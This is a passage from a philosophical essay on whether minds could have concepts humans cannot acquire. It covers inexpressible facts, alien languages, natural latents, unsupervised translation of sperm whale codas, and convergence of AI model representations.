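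The same test works for concepts, and it exposes a gap in Nagel's example. If the people whose mental age stays at nine fail at calculus only because they lose track of long explanations, then they are like the child at the chessboard and could learn it with more memory. Nagel needs them to be unable to acquire the concepts even with more memory. That may well be true for some of them and some concepts, but their failure to learn calculus doesn't establish it.

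### Martians who speak English

In 1987 Timothy Williamson presented Davidson with a dilemma. If we could express every truth, then either truth depends on human abilities, or everyone who speaks a language is potentially omniscient. Davidson wanted a general account of truth, so he could hardly accept that it depends on what one species can do. Williamson thought it absurd that learning to talk should make a person potentially omniscient.

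To support this, he argued that cats can probably think some simple thoughts but are physically incapable of thinking about complex numbers. Evolution could therefore produce creatures whose thoughts are as inaccessible to us as ours are to cats. His Martians speak fluent English and tell us that only their more "jejune" expressions have English equivalents. Their testimony is better evidence than the Saturnian's report that the Plutonians were talking, because the Martians are describing their own language and we can check that they understand ours.

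Besides giving the "superlanguage" reply, Mantykoski accepts that speakers are potentially omniscient and denies that this is absurd. He points out that plenty of sober scientists hope to uncover all the secrets of the universe, and says that if we fail, it will probably be because we aren't clever enough. He distinguishes intelligence, which comes in degrees, from rationality, which all language users have and cats do not. On his view, the Martians would differ from us only in intelligence, so the difference would be unlike the one between us and cats.

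On this view, a Martian concept would be like the concept of a Hausdorff space, a mathematical space where any two points have surrounding regions that don't overlap. Many English speakers could never grasp this concept, perhaps for biological reasons, but "Hausdorff space" is still an English phrase. Mantykoski thinks the Martians could add their own words to English in the same way.

Mantykoski allows that most Martian concepts might be too difficult for us in practice, and insists only that we could learn them in principle. But a person who can't grasp something for biological reasons could learn it only with a different brain. If "in principle" covers that, then Mantykoski and Williamson agree that there could be concepts no human being could acquire without a different brain. They disagree about whether the Martians' words would count as English. The comparison with "Hausdorff space"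 is also imperfect, because people who don't understand that phrase can rely on human mathematicians who do, whereas only Martians would understand the Martian words.

A thinker of any intelligence might also have concepts that we lack because its senses differ from ours. Mantykoski discusses Wolfgang Künne's example of a colour-blind community with a word, "gred", for everything we call green or red. They would say that all gred things have the same colour, which would be false if "gred" meant "green or red". Mantykoski answers that they could discover their mistake by noticing how easily other people find strawberries among leaves. They could certainly learn that green and red differ, and even build an instrument to detect the difference. They could then describe our concept of red, but they still could not see a strawberry as red.

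### Does reality depend on what we can think?

Nagel called the view he attacked a form of idealism because he thought it made what there is depend on what we can think. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward disputes this. He takes idealism to be the view that nothing could exist if there were no minds. Someone who thinks we could conceive of everything there is can still accept that there were mountains and foxes before there were people, and may be some after we are gone. She denies only that there has ever been anything we couldn't conceive of if we were around. And an idealist might think that our own minds have features none of us could conceive of.

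Edward seems right about the word, but Nagel's complaint can be stated without it. As Hofweber says, how the world is and what we can think seem to be two different things, so an exact match between them would need explaining. Idealism would explain it, because a world that came from our minds would naturally suit them. But there were electrons before there were people, which counts against idealism. If nothing else explains an exact match, we should not expect one.

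Hofweber thinks that something else does explain it. He denies that a clause like "that grass is green" refers to anything. Most philosophers assume that it refers to a fact or a proposition. There would then be a great many facts, and our sentences might express only some of them. Hofweber compares such clauses with the end of the sentence "My daughter wants a unicorn". It follows from this sentence that she wants something, although there are no unicorns. "Something" here just marks a gap that various words could fill.

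He treats talk of facts in a similar way. "Every fact is one that we can express" becomes an infinitely long conjunction:

⋀*p* (we can express that *p*)

On Hofweber's account, the claim that we can express every fact has one part for each sentence of our language: we can express that grass is green, that snow is white, and so on. Every part is true, because we express the thing in stating that we can express it. So no fact is inexpressible. Hofweber's full version also covers objects we have no names for, such as ones too far away ever to affect us. It counts a fact about such an object as expressible if we could state it once we had a name for the object.

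If this is right, the Martians may build better spaceships but can't represent more facts than we can. Hofweber accepts that this is a kind of idealism. On his view, the range of things that could be true depends on us, although which sentences are true does not in general. According to the summary of his later book, *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), our minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it. He says that the whole argument depends on the answer to a largely empirical question about how people use clauses beginning with "that".

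Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, agrees with Hofweber about these clauses and still rejects the conclusion. He reads "Some fact is inexpressible" as a claim about ways for the world to be:

∃*p* (we cannot express that *p*)

The world might be some way that we can't express. This claim isn't an abbreviation for a list of English sentences, and it is not obviously false. Trueman adds that no language spoken a thousand years ago could express quantum mechanics, and that in another thousand years there will surely be theories that present-day English can't express. So it is hard to deny that some fact is inexpressible in present-day English. On Hofweber's reading this has to be false, because every item on his list is a sentence of present-day English.

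Nagel's boy could also borrow Hofweber's argument. He could go through all the sentences he understands, find that he can express what each one means, and conclude that no fact is beyond him. Hofweber might say that the boy's conclusion is true in his language, and that our claim that he misses a good deal is true in ours. But then the Martians' claim that we miss a good deal could be true in theirs. Hofweber replies that whatever more they have would not be truth or content as we mean those words, but the boy could say the same to us. So even if Hofweber is right about the word "fact", the Martians might have concepts that no human could acquire. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, likewise argues that if some aspects of reality are beyond us, we should not describe them as facts or truths that we can't express.

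### "Socrates Plato"

Concepts that no human could acquire are hard to describe, but we can describe how a language might differ from ours. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund finds three ways it might differ in Cappelen and Dever's work.

A language might have strange predicates like "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. "Grue" applies to things that are green and observed before some future time, and to things that are blue and not observed before it. If that time is the year 2100, an emerald you look at today is grue, and so is a sapphire that nobody sees until 2150. Eklund thinks there could obviously be languages with words like this, including some so strange that we could never in practice learn them. He does not call these languages alien, because "grue" takes the same positions in a sentence as "green" and works in the same way.

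But these predicates may matter most to the question of what concepts we could acquire. Suppose a word applies to a face only if ten thousand measurements of the face stand in a certain relation. As with the grave stones, we could program a computer to follow the rule, but here no human being could learn to think with the concept. There could clearly be such concepts. Hofweber would put them with the list of sand grains, since we could learn them with unlimited memory, which no human being has.

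A language might instead be built from different kinds of parts. English sentences combine names with predicates, but a language without them need not be utterly foreign to us. In IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund describes a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no word for the moon but has a verb, "to moon". For "The moon rose above the river", its speakers say something like "Upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This is odd, but we can follow it because we already understand verbs.

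The philosopher Peter Sullivan considered a more extreme case, in which all the parts of a sentence belong to one category. In our language, such a sentence seems to be nonsense, like "Socrates Plato". But if people had a convention that putting two names side by side means that their bearers are identical, "Socrates Plato" would mean that Socrates is Plato, which is an ordinary false claim. In a language made only of predicates, "mortal senile wise" might mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Eklund concludes that a language can look foreign when it differs from ours only on the surface.

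In a review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) imagines aliens who make the same sounds as English speakers but whose meanings have a quite different structure. He asks how anyone could tell, since we can hear the words but not their content. Eklund suggests that AI systems might be an interesting case, because they learn language by general methods, and a language they developed for themselves might not have the structure of ours.

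The remaining kind of language has no sentences that are true or false. Eklund finds this less strange than it sounds, because some philosophers already think that moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe anything. It would be stranger if a language described the world without sentences that are true or false. For example, its speakers' utterances might limit how probable a listener should take various possibilities to be. Lewis wrote that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Eklund objects that this may hold only for familiar languages.

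Eklund believes that there could be languages with unfamiliar parts and languages without truth conditions. He asks "Why not?" and finds the arguments against such languages unconvincing. He doesn't rely on examples, because every one he discusses might turn out to be ordinary on closer analysis. Mahant quotes him as asking whether it wouldn't be a miracle if all possible languages were familiar to us. This is a decent reason to think that such languages are possible, but not to expect that anyone speaks one. Eklund also allows that if somebody did, humans might be able to learn it.

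### Borrowing a word from the angels

We might get round all these differences by borrowing a word, as with "gloobish". Suppose we hear angels say "flurg" and, without knowing what it means, let a word of our own, "F", stand for the same thing. It seems we can then talk about that thing too. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, makes a similar point about whole sentences. If Alice is thinking of exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence expressing that fact. Pruss adds that this might not work for every fact, because there may be a fact that people can only think of together with two others, and we have no way to single it out.

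Eklund answers the stipulation about "flurg" by saying that "F" may stand for the same thing as "flurg" but doesn't represent it in the same way. For example, we could let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise. The sentence "Socrates is wise" has one part for the man and another for what he is like, whereas "A" seems to have no such parts. Similarly, "flurg" might have a structure that matches the thing it represents, and our "F" would lack that structure.

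Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, replies that even the letter "A" could have the right structure. We could let its crossbar stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for being wise, and their touching for his having that property. The parts of the two expressions only need to correspond, as do the ways they are combined. So he proposes a bolder stipulation, that "F" should have whatever structure makes "flurg" a good representation. He grants that people might never manage this in practice, but sees nothing that rules it out.

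I doubt that a stipulation can do this much. We could assign the parts of "A" because we already knew about Socrates and wisdom. With "flurg", we would be declaring that our word has a structure without knowing what the structure is. That declaration wouldn't give the word the structure, just as calling my key "the key that fits your door" wouldn't give it the right shape.

Richardson thinks something would still be missing even if the stipulation worked. He distinguishes two ways to understand an utterance. You understand it indirectly if you know, believe or perceive that it means such and such. You understand it directly if, on hearing it, you think or believe the very thing it means. We could understand the angels' language indirectly, by knowing that "flurg" stands for whatever it does, but we might be unable to think what an angel thinks on hearing the word. Richardson therefore defines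 an alien language as one that nobody can directly understand in full without mental resources that familiar languages don't require.

This seems the better view. If we borrowed a word from the angels, we would all be like the sister at home, who could use "marru" but not think with it. Unlike her, we might never become able to think with the word we had borrowed. But an alien language in Richardson's sense need not be beyond us. He imagines one that people can directly understand only by forming mental pictures. Humans can form mental pictures, so we might be able to learn this language, even though it would count as alien if our own languages don't require them.

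### Should we expect such concepts?

Nagel's superior beings, Williamson's Martians and Eklund's "Why not?" are arguments about what is possible. Before discussing the word "that", Hofweber collects some reasons to expect that part of reality is in fact beyond us. These reasons are worth considering apart from his answer to them, because that answer depends on a disputed account of language.

Our minds evolved to deal with medium-sized objects that we could eat, avoid or pick up. Hofweber is right that it would be surprising if they were good enough for everything else. But physicists have learned to think about superposition, which our ancestors had no need to understand. So our evolutionary history makes it likely that our minds have limits, but we can't work out from it where those limits are.

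Another argument is that there are more facts than English sentences. We could in principle number all the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the real numbers, because there are too many. For each real number, there is the fact that it is a real number. This may show that English has too few sentences to state every fact, but it gives no reason to expect new concepts. All these facts involve the concept of a real number, which we already have, and we lack only names for most of the numbers.

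The comparison with simpler creatures is more persuasive. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but could never represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Mantykoski would say that bees, like cats, have no language, and that once a creature has one, no concept is closed to it in principle. Some skills are like that. For example, someone who can add on paper can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. But nearly all people have a language, and they still differ greatly in which concepts they can learn. If such differences exist within one species, it is reasonable to expect that minds much more powerful than ours, or built very differently, would have some concepts that we could not acquire. That doesn't tell us whether any such minds exist. If part of reality is beyond us, it may be beyond everyone else too, in which case nobody has the concepts for it.

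It may also seem odd that we never run into anything of this kind. Hofweber imagines opening a door and being able to say only "wow", because none of our concepts fit what is there. He uses the whole numbers to explain why this doesn't happen. Suppose that some people know only these numbers, and can only add, subtract and multiply. They find that 7 × 8 is 56, that 7 − 8 is −1, and that every other result is also a whole number. They would naturally think that there are no other numbers, although infinitely many fractions lie between 0 and 1. Our thinking may be similar. When we go from an event to its cause or from a fact to its explanation, each step may take us only to something else that we can think.

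This would explain why we meet nothing inconceivable, but it also means that our experience would be much the same if nothing inconceivable existed. Still, those people could find it strange that they can multiply 2 by one of their numbers to get 6 or 56, but never to get 1. We might get a similar hint if we could ask a question but every answer we could state was wrong. McGinn has suggested that philosophers make so little progress because of limits in the human mind. But problems can go unsolved for centuries for more ordinary reasons, and mathematicians have often solved such problems by inventing a new concept.

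## Can a translation be found when no vocabulary is shared at the start?

Sela's interpreter knew none of Sela's words when she arrived, but she could see the rain when Sela said "Tiru". Suppose instead that she had only a notebook of Sela's sentences. She could still try to match Sela's words with her own so that the translated sentences were true or at least sensible. Whether only one such match exists is partly a mathematical question, which researchers have answered for some simplified cases.

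### A family of three

Suppose the notebook contains four sentences: "Tel om Ras", "Ras om Tel", "Tel vu Nim" and "Ras vu Nim". The interpreter guesses that they are about a family she knows, in which Ann and Bob are married and have a son, Cal. She also guesses that "om" means "is married to" and "vu" means "is a parent of". Of the six ways to match the three names with the three people, only two make all four sentences true.

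| Sentence | If Tel is Ann and Ras is Bob | If Tel is Bob and Ras is Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Tel om Ras | Ann is married to Bob | Bob is married to Ann |
| Ras om Tel | Bob is married to Ann | Ann is married to Bob |
| Tel vu Nim | Ann is a parent of Cal | Bob is a parent of Cal |
| Ras vu Nim | Bob is a parent of Cal | Ann is a parent of Cal |

Nim must be Cal, but nothing in the notebook shows which parent is Tel, because swapping Ann and Bob leaves the whole list of facts unchanged. Repeating the notebook's sentences a thousand times would not help.

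A different kind of sentence might remove the symmetry. Ann is taller than Bob, and Cal is the shortest of the three. Suppose the interpreter finds "Tel ke Ras" on another page. If "ke" means "is taller than", Tel is Ann, but if it means "is shorter than", Tel is Bob. Then she finds "Tel ke Nim". Since both parents are taller than Cal, "ke" can't mean "is shorter than", so Tel is Ann. The extra sentences removed the symmetry, even though she didn't know the word "ke" when she started.

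### Natural properties

This worked because the interpreter considered only sensible meanings for "om", "vu" and "ke". If a word can stand for any relation, every way of matching the names to people fits. For example, Tel could be Cal, Ras could be Bob and Nim could be Ann. "Om" could then stand for a relation that holds between Cal and Bob, in both directions, and between nobody else. "Vu" could stand for a relation that Cal and Bob each have to Ann, and that holds in no other case. All four original sentences would again be true.

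The same trick works for any consistent set of sentences, as long as the world contains enough things for the words to stand for. Hilary Putnam used it to argue that a theory that passed every test we could devise could not be false, because some interpretation would always make it true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found this conclusion incredible and looked for the constraint on meaning that Putnam had left out.

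Lewis proposed that some things and classes are better candidates for meanings than others because they match real similarities and differences in the world. He ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. Even the grue things form a far better class than things picked at random. Philosophers now call the better candidates more natural. Lewis thought that the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were more natural the more briefly one could define them in terms of these. On his view, the right interpretation best balances making people's theories true against giving their words natural meanings.

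Many philosophers sum up Lewis's view as "meaning is use plus naturalness", but *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that this is a fallible rule of thumb and not his actual theory.

Putnam's general reply to proposals of this kind was that adding "words stand for natural things" to a theory adds another sentence to interpret, and some strange interpretation will make it true. Lewis answered that his constraint was that words should in fact stand for natural things, not that this sentence should be true. Similarly, if a club admits only adults, a child does not become eligible when someone reinterprets the word "adult".

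Lewis's answer seems right but incomplete. It gives strangers something in common before they share a word, but naturalness doesn't help with Ann and Bob, since each is as natural a thing to name as the other. It may not settle "gavagai" either, since Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. And a stranger's natural concepts need not be ones we have. Lewis pointed out that people had words for sticks, cats and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks. A Plutonian's vocabulary might be unfamiliar to us because it is more natural than ours.

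### Two thinkers who make the same predictions

Lewis did not say how two thinkers could find out which of their concepts the other was bound to have. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition that the thinkers could in principle check by calculation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things and make exactly the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity in the explanation that nobody observes directly. Alice might explain the readings of two thermometers by the temperature of the room, while Bob explains them by something Alice has never thought of. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever his is.

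Call the two observed things X₁ and X₂, and Alice's latent variable Λ. The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at rest in a container is close to being one. It can be measured from a small region of the gas, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about the molecules' motion in one region by observing a distant region.

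Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's and Bob's latent variables both meet the mediation condition, Alice's is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant. For the exact case, suppose Alice's variable is redundant but Bob's leaves open whether hers is 3 or 4. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so X₁ would sometimes indicate 3 while X₂ indicated 4. But redundancy means that they always indicate the same number, so Bob's variable can't leave the question open. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. To be computable from whatever Bob chooses, Alice's variable must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

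### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. She doesn't know its bias, the probability that it lands heads, and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the first batch contains 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knew the bias, she would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

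The bias meets the redundancy condition only roughly. A batch with 700 heads shows that the bias is 0.70, give or take 0.03, but doesn't reveal its tenth decimal place. *approximately deterministic natural latents* notes that a die's bias is likewise determined only "to reasonable precision". With that qualification, the bias is both the smallest summary of everything in one batch that matters to the other and the largest piece of information that someone could calculate from either batch alone.

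Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder quantity: whether at least half the flips in the first batch were heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. Carol starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which side the first batch will favour. Someone who has seen only the second batch still has 0.058 bits on average. The theorem implies that anyone who knows a quantity that mediates between the batches has at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

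Suppose Bob has never thought about probabilities. He describes coins by their odds, saying "three to one" where Alice says 0.75, or perhaps by how far the weight lies from the centre. As long as whatever he tracks accounts for the whole connection between the two batches, Alice can almost always work out from it which side came up more often, without knowing in advance how he thinks about coins.

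### How much Alice and Bob already agree on

Alice and Bob need no common vocabulary, because translation relies on shared predictions instead of shared concepts. They must observe the same things, agree on how to divide them into X₁ and X₂, and give every possible outcome the same probability. Each must also have a latent variable that explains the whole connection between the two parts.

The theorem would not apply to the researchers and the sisters who sorted river stones, because they don't make the same predictions. One sister can predict which basket the other will choose, but the researchers can't. The theorem applies even less to Plutonians who click about things we can't sense, since we would share no suitable observations with them.

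Nearly identical predictions may not be enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a cable that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable outputs its input unchanged, while Bob is almost certain that its output is random. Each gives the other's view about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being right. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. But Alice's latent variable is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

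Alice and Bob arguably don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense, since they expect completely different things to come out of the cable. The example may show only that this is a poor measure of agreement. An addition to the post describes a way of constructing latent variables that do stay similar when the predictions are similar, though it describes the provable bound for this method as mediocre.

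Redundancy is a demanding condition, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. A looser definition covers more cases. Suppose that below a certain temperature a bathroom mirror fogs and people get goose pimples. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at her arms, but she still doesn't know the exact temperature. Temperature is a natural latent here by the looser definition. The stricter definition excludes it, but includes whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was meant to prove that whenever something approximately meets the looser definition, something also approximately meets the stricter one. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred and Jeremy, reports that they found a fatal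 flaw in the proof after working through it for about 20 hours. A new proof followed in August 2026. If it is right, two thinkers in such a case can count on sharing the coarse distinction between cold and not cold, even if only one of them has a concept of temperature.

Even when Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's, Bob may lack her concept. He might remember all 1,000 flips in the first batch and use the list to predict the second. This list meets the mediation condition, and Alice can calculate the approximate bias from it. But Bob may never have noticed that some coins favour heads, in which case he has the information without the concept, like the psychologists who studied Fido. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with little room to store or transmit information will tend to settle on natural latents, because these are the shortest summaries that suffice. That seems likely,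 but it is a prediction about how such systems develop and does not follow from the theorem.

### Translating without examples

Alice and Bob see the same coin, but a person with a recording of animal calls may not know what the animals were looking at. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a person could learn to translate the calls without any examples paired with their meanings. Several of these researchers work with Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate.

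They begin with an example in Welsh. Suppose someone has three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

She also knows, in English, that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, and sharks are the only one of these animals that she knows eat their own kind, so "siarc" is probably "shark". "Eog" occurs with "siarc", so it must be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". This translation is roughly correct.

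To generalise the method, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the translator has a *prior*, a measure of how plausible each English sentence is as something the animals might say. She tries every candidate mapping from messages to English on all the recorded messages and chooses the one whose output is most plausible overall. A language model trained on a lot of text could supply the prior. For example, GPT-3 assigned "the calf nursed from its mother" a probability more than 1,000 times that of "the calf nursed from its father".

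Mistakes tend to show up because one wrong word makes other sentences less plausible. Suppose a whale says it has just come back from the reef, then says there were a lot of sea turtles at the reef. If a translator mistranslates "reef" as "ocean basin" in the first sentence alone, the story is incoherent, and GPT-3 assigned this text a probability about 10,000 times lower than the correct version. Making the same mistake throughout produces a more coherent story, but it puts turtles where there are none, and the text is still about 1,000 times less likely than the correct version.

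This is the principle of charity as a calculation, since the translator assumes that whales mostly say things that make sense for whales.

### How large the error can be

Goldwasser and colleagues proved limits on the error for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states that one thing has a certain relation to another, as in the Welsh example. With at least 99% probability, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most

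O( log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*) ),

where *n* is the number of things English can name, *r* is the number the animals can name, *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* is the number of recorded messages. The agreement between the animals' facts and ours is α, which is 1 if they match completely and close to 0 if they are nearly unrelated. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier.

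The second part of the formula shrinks as the recordings accumulate, but the first doesn't contain *m*, so a translator with unlimited recordings could still make mistakes. These come from symmetries like the one between Ann and Bob. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of several triangles of facts that look alike, where nobody can tell which triangle in one language matches which in the other. A richer language is easier to translate because it has more facts about each thing, and so fewer such symmetries. But the number of facts needed grows quickly as agreement falls, because halving α makes the first part four times as large.

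Experiments with invented languages supported the main prediction that more complex languages allow more accurate translation. One language had names for 9 things and the other for 10, with about five facts about each. Even with languages this small, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the names.

The other kind of language need not have any grammar. All that it shares with English is that a fraction α of possible messages is nonsense in both, like "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most

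O( log |Θ| / (α × min(*m*, |*T*|)) ),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators and |*T*| is the number of different messages in the language. Translation succeeds if describing the translator takes far less information than describing the language. A translator can be fairly simple because, for instance, it doesn't have to know that calves nurse from their mothers. Only the prior needs to know that.

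Both results assume that one of the candidate translators is correct and that different messages always have different translations. Neither accounts for the search time, which could be impractically long. The most important assumptions for the question of alien concepts are that every message has an English translation and that the prior never rules out the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues define the right translation as what a mermaid fluent in both languages would say. They recognise that she might lack words for some of what whales discuss, since whales perceive their surroundings partly by echolocation. They suggest she might then just say "something about echolocation".

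Like "Stich's favorite belief", the translation "something about echolocation" doesn't give the content of the message. If different messages get this same translation, the translations are no longer one-to-one. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch an extension for such cases, but the error limits described here don't apply to them.

The theory therefore relies on a shared world instead of shared concepts. Whales and people live on the same planet, where some things are common, some are rare and some never happen, and the translator relies on this. If whales mostly talked about things that English can describe only vaguely, the prior would give the translator little help in judging which translation was more plausible.

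It is also hard to know whether a translation has succeeded. Millions of fluent translations that stayed consistent over the years would be a good sign, but they could still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural, so neither has a reason to suspect an error.

### What is known about codas

The theory has not yet had a real test, because researchers are still describing the whales' signals. Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short patterned series of clicks. They live in family groups that belong to larger clans, and each clan has its own dialect. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) distinguishes two sources of information in a coda, the rhythm of the clicks and the frequencies within each click.

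Most recent attention has gone to the frequencies of the clicks. *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* compares them to human vowels. Shavit-Weiner reports in *Sperm whale clicks contain vowel-like patterns similar to human speech* that a later study used 3,948 codas from 15 whales recorded off Dominica, and that 1,144 of the codas were clear enough to analyse in detail. The clicks had one of two "vowels", with either one frequency peak or two. In one common type of coda, about half had each "vowel", while other types mostly had the one with a single peak.

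Human vowels distinguish words with different meanings, as in "bit" and "bat", but nobody has shown that the whales' vowels do the same. The researchers say that the meanings of codas "have not been established", as quoted in a Gizmodo article on SoylentNews. Their leader, the linguist Gašper Beguš, hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031, including ones related to diving and sleep.

Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Rhythm of the Deep*, analysed 1,952 codas and found that the last two codas predict the next one better than the last one alone. As with the Indus signs, though, order can matter in a system that isn't a language. Watching the whales is more useful, because researchers can check which codas go with which circumstances. *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby* (Baisas, 2026) reports one such connection. A translator who could link even a few codas to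 ships or dives would no longer depend entirely on what sounded plausible in English.

### Matching the insides of two AI models

Translation without examples already works in one case where the answers can be checked. Many AI models turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and give texts with similar meanings similar lists. An embedding is like a text's position on a map with several hundred dimensions. Two models trained separately put the same text in unrelated positions, so comparing their numbers directly is usually useless. But the two maps might still have the same shape, for example if one is a rotated copy of the other.

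Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a program called vec2vec to translate from one model's embeddings to another's. They gave it one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages, so it never saw two embeddings of the same text. Its translations had to be hard to tell apart from the second model's real embeddings, translating an embedding there and back had to recover the original, and two texts had to be about as similar to each other after translation as before.

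Jha and colleagues tested it on new texts. They translated the first model's embedding of each text and checked whether the second model's closest embedding was the one for the same text. The table leaves out pairs of text models built on the same underlying design, because most of those could be matched almost perfectly without translation.

| Texts | Number to choose from | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
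| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, where one model had also trained on images | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Guessing would be right about once in 8,192 tries, so the result in the first row is far better than chance. The translations also kept much of what the texts said. For some pairs of models, another program could use the translated embeddings to recover information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails. In one test, which is useful for comparison with the codas, vec2vec matched 81% of texts when it had 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but only 1% when it had 10,000.

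The results for the medical records and for the model trained on images show how much the method depends on similarity between the texts and between the models. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Someone translating a truly unknown system would need a way to recognise the best attempt without knowing the answers.

Here, shared statistics replace shared concepts. The text models had all learned from large amounts of human writing, and vec2vec assumed that both sets of embeddings came from texts of the same general kind. In human writing, passages about diseases relate in typical ways to passages about doctors, films and football, and both models had learned these relations. We can't expect to find the same pattern in a whale's codas.

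### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Jha and colleagues were testing a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they are all learning about the same world. If this were true in general, a very different mind that understood the world well might also represent it much as we do.

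Much of the evidence came from comparing an item's nearest neighbours in two models. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 pictures with captions. For a picture of a dog on a beach, she finds the ten most similar pictures according to an image model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. If seven of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the overlap is 70%. For two unrelated models, it would be about 1%.

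*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated such comparisons with millions of items instead of 1,024. The overlap between image and language models fell when the number of neighbours stayed small, while models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped. It was stable between image and language models only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. This makes sense if the two kinds of model sort items into similar broad groups. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog on a beach may be the only other dogs. In a collection with thousands of dogs, the overlap also depends on which dogs each model treats as most alike, and the models match much less on that.

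Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models get higher similarity scores partly just because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that items no longer matched, and counted only the amount by which a score exceeded those from the shuffled data. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared. The representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. They therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are neighbours.

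Their correction may have removed too much. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting this highest score can itself make the trend in overall similarity disappear. They conclude that whether models converge in overall structure remains open. The finding that models agree about neighbours is better supported, but it is much weaker than the original hypothesis.

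Even perfect agreement between two models would not show what either represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a further account of what fixes the content of a model's internal states, since two models might agree just by picking up the same accidental correlations. Jha and colleagues could read the emails behind the embeddings because the emails were in English. If two Plutonian machines had learned from Plutonian clicks, vec2vec might match their embeddings equally well, and we would still have no idea what the clicks meant.

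## Does looking inside an AI system show what it believes?

Sela's interpreter could hear what Sela said and watch what she did, but could not look inside her head. Someone who studies an AI system can record every number in it, change any of them, and run the system again from the same starting point. Lewis imagined an interpreter with complete physical knowledge of Karl, and AI researchers can come close to having the equivalent for an AI system. If a difference in concepts leaves any trace, it should be in what they can record, so perhaps an interpreter could find out what the system believes without first sharing its concepts.

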